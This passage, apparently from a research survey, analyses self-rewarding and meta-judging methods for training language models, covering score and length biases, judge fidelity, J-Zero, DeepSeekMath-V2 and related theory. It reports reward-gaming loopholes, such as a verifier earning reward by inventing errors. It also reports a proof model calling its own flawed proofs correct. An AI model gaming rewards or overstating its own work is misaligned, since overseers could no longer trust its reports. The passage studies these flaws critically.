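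The score bias passes into the training data. Suppose a response deserves a 4, and its 11 judgments are three 3s, five 4s and three 5s. A meta-judge that always prefers the higher score gives one of the 5s the highest Elo score and one of the 3s the lowest. DPO then makes the text of the 5 more probable and the text of the 3 less probable, although both scores are wrong by one point. Training doesn't use the five accurate judgments. The method also picks the response whose scores vary most, which gives the meta-judge more chances to favor a higher score.

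Training on such pairs teaches the judge to give higher scores. The mean score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two iterations. All the responses it scored came from the seed model, so better responses can't explain the rise. The bias may also reinforce itself, because the judge and the meta-judge share their parameters. A model trained to write judgments with high scores may be more likely to choose such judgments when it compares them. Wu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

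High scores are harmless if they all rise by the same amount, since the method only uses which response is better. But scores are capped at 5, which makes good responses harder to tell apart. Suppose a judge gives a good response a 5 in 90% of judgments and a slightly worse one a 5 in 80%, and otherwise gives a 4. The expected averages are 4.9 and 4.8. With 11 judgments each, the better response gets the higher average only about 64% of the time. The two tie about 20% of the time, and the worse response scores higher about 16% of the time.

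In the preprint, Wu and colleagues offered a partial defence. The judge had begun to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole numbers, and they argued that these finer steps help to separate responses of different quality. They may be right, but they did not check whether the fractions track quality, and the counts from the fixed pairs suggest otherwise. Meta-Rewarding's judge tied on 16 pairs after iteration 1 and on 39 after iteration 2. Self-Rewarding's judge also had 37 ties after iteration 2, so judge training may not be the only cause, but its ties later fell to 8 while Meta-Rewarding's judge still had 37. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues list the judge's reduced ability to tell responses apart as a limitation.

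The meta-judge also had a length bias. It chose judgments that were longer on average than those it rejected, which would have taught the judge to write ever longer explanations. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues discarded pairs whose chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 in iteration 1 and 1,000 in iteration 2, presumably in characters. These limits were loose, since the judging prompt asks for a justification of at most 100 words, or roughly 600 characters. Below the limit, a judgment can still win because it is longer.

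### What changed between the preprint and the conference version

The numbers for the judge are the same in both versions of the paper, but the conference version leaves out two caveats. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that the judge's improved correlation with human rankings did not last, probably because the model's own responses had drifted away from what people write. They also acknowledged that the judge had improved little at evaluating responses it had not generated. The conference version ends its discussion of human rankings with the "notable increase in correlation" and omits the second caveat from its limitations.

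The results on fixed pairs also moved from the main text to the appendix. The main table now contains only the self-selected pairs, where the final agreement without ties is 79.33%, compared with 59.54% on the fixed pairs. A lack of space may well explain these cuts, since the conference version is shorter throughout. The appendix still shows the correlation falling from 0.382 to 0.326, but someone who reads only the main text will get too favourable an impression. Silva and colleagues include both caveats in their survey.

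The missing caveat about other responses matters for anyone who wants to use the trained model as a general-purpose judge. Wu and colleagues' explanation for the fading gain is plausible but untested. Iterations 3 and 4 trained only the actor, which could have weakened the judge even if the responses had not drifted.

### Can a model recognise its own good judgments?

Experiments with untrained meta-judges suggest that score bias is a general problem, especially for small models, rather than something specific to this training run.

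Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, used meta-judging to filter judgments. A model compared 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, each with one objectively correct response. A meta-judge then rated each judgment from 1 to 5, and they kept only those rated above 4.5. They measured success by precision, the share of the kept judgments that were right.

GPT-4o-mini's judgments were right 61.71% of the time. When the same model filtered them with a prompt adapted from Meta-Rewarding, precision rose to 68.89%. Precision rose in knowledge, reasoning and coding but fell in mathematics, from 78.57% to 71.43%. With only 56 mathematics questions, that fall could be due to chance. Precision also doesn't account for correct judgments that the filter discards.

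When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Wu and colleagues' seed model, filtered its own judgments, precision rose only from 50.29% to 51.76%, about the level of a coin toss. With GPT-4o as the meta-judge and a more detailed rubric, precision reached 67.77%. The small model had therefore produced judgments worth keeping but could not identify them. JudgeBench is harder and more factual than the everyday prompts in Meta-Rewarding, so an 8-billion-parameter meta-judge may do better on those prompts. Still, the result makes it less surprising that the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding relied on scores and positions.

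More judgments do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a meta-judge choose among judgments from several different models. They counted how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that should not affect it, such as swapping the responses or padding one of them. Overall, the meta-judges were slightly less consistent than single judges, typically by no more than 2%. A meta-judge choosing between two judgments was less consistent than a single judge, but one with more judgments to choose from was equally consistent overall and more consistent when the responses were swapped.

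Ma and colleagues also added a judge designed to have no positional bias, but the meta-judge did not choose that judge's judgments more often than the others. These experiments measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Silva and colleagues similarly conclude that meta-judging across the field mostly checks whether judgments are internally consistent, and that models with shared biases are poorly suited to correct one another.

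The survey also covers a more direct test of meta-judging as a source of training data. Researchers used DPO to train a judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of its own judgments. They chose the better judgment in each pair by its match with a known correct score, by majority vote or by the model's own rating. Pairs based on correct scores raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, from 0.68 to 0.75, while pairs based on its own ratings left it at 0.68. Preference training can improve a judge of this size if the labels are good, but the model could not supply such labels itself. It favoured judgments with higher scores even before preference training.

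## What later experiments and theory say about self-judging loops

A model that labels its own training data gets no new information from outside. If its judge overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the actor learns to write more answers of that kind, and the model scores the next round with the same fault. When Chu and colleagues introduced J-Zero in August 2026, they objected that it is unclear what new information about preferences could enter the loop if one model produces every signal.

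The labels can be unreliable. A model trained with DPO can rank a pair of responses by its written verdict as a judge or by the reward in the DPO formula, which is higher for the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with Self-Rewarding for three iterations and found that the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can be at most about 75%. The result doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether the errors grow as training continues.

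### When the judge changes with the actor

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested whether errors do grow. They studied Self-Rewarding and a variant called CREAM, but not Meta-Rewarding. Their main measure is self-reward fidelity, the judge's agreement with an outside evaluator on responses that the current model writes:

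$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r(x,y)|\,\big].$$

Here $o$ is the score from the outside evaluator, GPT-5, and $r$ is the judge's score, both between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of responses on which GPT-5 and the judge agree. Answer quality is the average of GPT-5's scores.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B responded to prompts from a safety dataset and judged each response safe or unsafe. Three ordinary iterations of Self-Rewarding raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%.

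Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of the judge's correct labels. With initial fidelity at 80.6%, quality still rose by 0.3 points over three iterations. Quality fell by 6.1 points when initial fidelity was 76.3%, and by 13.3 points when it was 72.1%. At 17.0%, the model collapsed to a final quality of 11.6%.

Wrong labels would harm any kind of training, so these results don't yet show that the loop adds to the harm. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared the usual updated judge with a frozen judge, a copy of the initial model that stays fixed while the actor trains. Both runs began with the same corrupted update. The researchers did not tamper with later labels, and the runs differed only in which judge evaluated the new responses.

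| Initial fidelity | Further change in quality, updated judge | Further change in quality, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | −0.1 to 0 points |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | −0.1 to 0 points |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

At 72.1%, the corrupted update itself seems to account for only about half a point of the 13.3-point fall. The other 12.8 points were lost after the tampering had stopped. This strongly supports the objection, at least for a judge that starts out unreliable.

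The cause is probably that the actor and the judge share their parameters. Let $L_{\mathrm{judge}}$ measure the judge's errors, let $g$ be the gradient that trains the actor, and let $\eta$ be the size of the training step. For a small step,

$$L_{\mathrm{judge}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\mathrm{judge}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{\mathrm{judge}}(\theta),\,g\rangle.$$

If the inner product in the last term is positive, training the actor also improves the judge, which fits the side effect that Yuan and colleagues saw in Self-Rewarding. If bad labels turn it negative, training the actor makes the judge worse, and that worse judge produces the next labels. Zhu and colleagues proved both cases for a single step, but did not prove that the decline must continue over many iterations.

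A model can write good answers and still be too poor a judge to train itself. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, declined even without corrupted labels. Its answer quality began at 88.6%, close to the 8B model's, but its judge's fidelity, or agreement with GPT-5, was only 71.8%. After three ordinary iterations, quality fell to 45.4% and fidelity to 44.4%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected enough wrong labels to raise initial fidelity to about 80%, the model improved for one or two iterations and then levelled off.

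There is no universal fidelity threshold. Qwen3-4B started at 78.5% fidelity and improved slightly on a set of reasoning questions. That starting level lies between those at which the 8B model gained and lost quality on safety prompts. These percentages cannot be compared with the Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with GPT-4, which was measured on pairs of responses rather than single ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that manipulating only the training prompts can make an otherwise stable loop decline.

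### When an updated judge does better

Updating the judge helped in J-Zero, which uses three models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. The Challenger earns more reward when the Solver scores badly, minus a penalty for repetition, and the Solver earns more for high scores. The Challenger and Solver start from the same language model, but the judge starts as a separate, existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The "zero data" in J-Zero's full title therefore refers only to the loop, since the judge had already learned preferences before the loop began.

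Chu and colleagues did not let the judge's scores decide what the judge should learn. They trained it on two kinds of preference pairs, in equal numbers, and ordered each pair by how they had produced the responses:

- In a role pair, the Solver's answer is the chosen response and the Challenger's answer to the same task is the rejected one. Only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five easier parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is the chosen response, and the Solver's direct answer is the rejected one.

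Neither rule is always right. Chu and colleagues checked both by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in both orders, dropping ties. Claude's judgments matched the role pairs 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as harder tasks narrowed the gap between Solver and Challenger. For subtask pairs, agreement was 21.1% in the first iteration, because the Solver could not yet answer the subtasks reliably. It passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached roughly 70% to 80%. An equal mix of the two therefore matched Claude's judgments about 55% of the time in the first iteration and around 70% later.

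These noisy labels were still useful. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.58 to 20.81 with an updated judge and to 16.37 with a frozen one. The gain with the frozen judge was therefore about 60% of the gain with the updated one. On tasks with checkable answers, the final scores were 54.38 with the updated judge and 52.72 with the frozen one. Scores with the frozen judge rose about as fast for only three iterations and then levelled off, while scores with the updated judge rose through all ten.

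The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Nearly all of that gain came from hard pairs, in which the better response has the plainer style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly. The judge had become less biased toward polished writing, a bias that an actor could otherwise exploit.

J-Zero helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, raising its open-ended score only from 16.97 to 17.32. Chu and colleagues also did not test a judge that writes out its reasoning, as Meta-Rewarding's judge does.

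The two studies are compatible because they update the judge in different ways. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the actor trains on the judge's verdicts, and this training also changes the judge, so a mistaken verdict can damage the judge. In J-Zero, training the Solver does not change the judge's parameters, and the judge learns from comparisons that its mistakes cannot reverse.

Training length also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared frozen and updated judges over only three iterations, and in J-Zero the frozen judge's limits took longer than that to appear. Without corrupted labels, their 8B model finished slightly ahead with the updated judge, at 92.2% against about 91.5%, though a gap that small in single runs may be chance. A frozen judge is safer when labels are poor, but eventually it can no longer distinguish good responses from better ones.

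Meta-Rewarding is closer to the loop in Zhu and colleagues' study, because its roles share parameters and its pairs of judgments lack the independent ordering that J-Zero relies on.

### Checking judgments with expert labels

Judging judgments can also work when the training uses human labels. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The model's verifier, which does the judge's job, reads a proof, lists any problems, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal error.

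At first, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier only to match scores from mathematical experts. The reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. That leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that invents an error and gives 0 earns as much as one that finds the real error. Meta-verification closes the loophole in four steps:

1. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the verifier's score.
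2. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these expert scores.
3. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. A correct score of 0 with an invented error now earns $1 \times 0 = 0$ if the meta-verifier spots the invention.
4. They trained the improved verifier on both tasks, so that one model could check proofs and check analyses of proofs.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

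Meta-verification later saved human labour. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and several meta-verifications checked every analysis that reported a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed a majority vote, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

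When the proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws, which is the weakness that worries critics of self-judging. The researchers therefore rewarded honest self-assessment, giving a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the model's analysis of it. If a proof is worthless, the model can earn 0.24 by accurately admitting its faults but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

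The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. The results took a great deal of computation, with up to 64 checks per proof, and no comparison isolates what meta-verification contributed.

Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge has a harder task, because applying its rubric involves more opinion than checking whether a specific error exists. It also has no expert labels showing what a good judgment looks like. A bias toward high scores, like the one that came to dominate Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge, would also do less harm in DeepSeek's system, because a separate part of the reward ties the verifier's score to the expert's.

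### Repairs to the loop

Other researchers have tried to make self-judging safer without adding labels. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argued that small models go wrong because training forces a firm choice between responses of nearly equal quality. CREAM ranks the responses twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous iteration. Both rankings use the reward in the DPO formula, not written judgments. The more the rankings agree, the more firmly the model trains on the preference:

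$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w),$$

where $C$ is the consistency between the rankings. Ordinary DPO always gains a little more by widening the gap between two responses. With $C=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen response with 80% probability, and going further raises it. With $C=0.5$, the pair teaches no preference at all.

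CREAM reduces the damage but does not prevent it. Two successive versions of a model can easily make the same mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' test without corrupted labels, Llama-3.2-3B finished at 56.4% with CREAM and 45.4% with ordinary Self-Rewarding, down from 88.6% before training.

Zhu and colleagues' own fix slows the judge's drift. At the start of each iteration, the method finds the directions of parameter change that would most directly alter the judge's verdicts on 16 sample responses. It then halves the part of each training update that lies along those directions. With this fix, the 3B model finished at 84.4%, and three stronger models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points of their usual gains.

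Another problem is that as the actor improves, its worst responses improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from a Self-Rewarding run and found that the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. As the responses become more alike, the gradients that raise one and lower the other nearly cancel, and training stalls. To widen the gap, they take rejected responses from the initial model when those score lower, and train a temporary "future" model to supply chosen responses when those score higher.

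With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 27.94%, compared with 19.92% for Self-Rewarding with a similar amount of computation. Using only the old rejected responses gave 25.73%, so they account for most of the gain. The advantage was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 38.70% compared with 35.57%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with outside judges. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the model's own judging, and a 13-billion-parameter judge did clearly better. They did not compare their method with Meta-Rewarding and left combining the two to future work.

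### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of such loops. Their model does not write judgments. Its reward for a response is the log-probability it already gives that response:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO shows what one ideal update does:

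$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each update shifts probability toward the answers the model already finds likely. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and $\beta=1$. A's probability rises to 69% after one update, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not A is correct.

Fu and colleagues measure a model's starting point by its condition number, the average inverse probability of its own most likely answer $y_t^*$:

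$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

A model that gives its top answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a condition number of 2, and one that gives it 1% has a condition number of 100. The number grows quickly with the length of the response. If a response has 100 word pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and the condition number is roughly 38,000.

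Their first theorem concerns a single update, which fails on a prompt if the new model still gives its top answer a probability of at most one half. For some hard problems, the failure rate of any self-rewarding method is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could choose from. An unsure model therefore needs many examples before one update can reliably make it confident.

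The second theorem covers $T$ iterations. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\cdot\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any iteration, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with more iterations. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra iteration divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration lets a model overcome a poor start.

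That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so even unlimited iterations can at most halve the bound. The theorem also assumes a minimum level of confidence throughout training, which is part of the stability it is meant to explain.

More fundamentally, the theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident but not that it is correct. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer has a condition number of $1/0.9\approx1.11$, close to the ideal value of 1, and further updates would make it more sure. Rewarding confidence can help when the most likely answer is usually right, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models. But the condition number doesn't distinguish those tasks from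 ones where the model is confidently wrong. Telling them apart requires a comparison with something outside the model, such as the GPT-5 scores used to measure self-reward fidelity.
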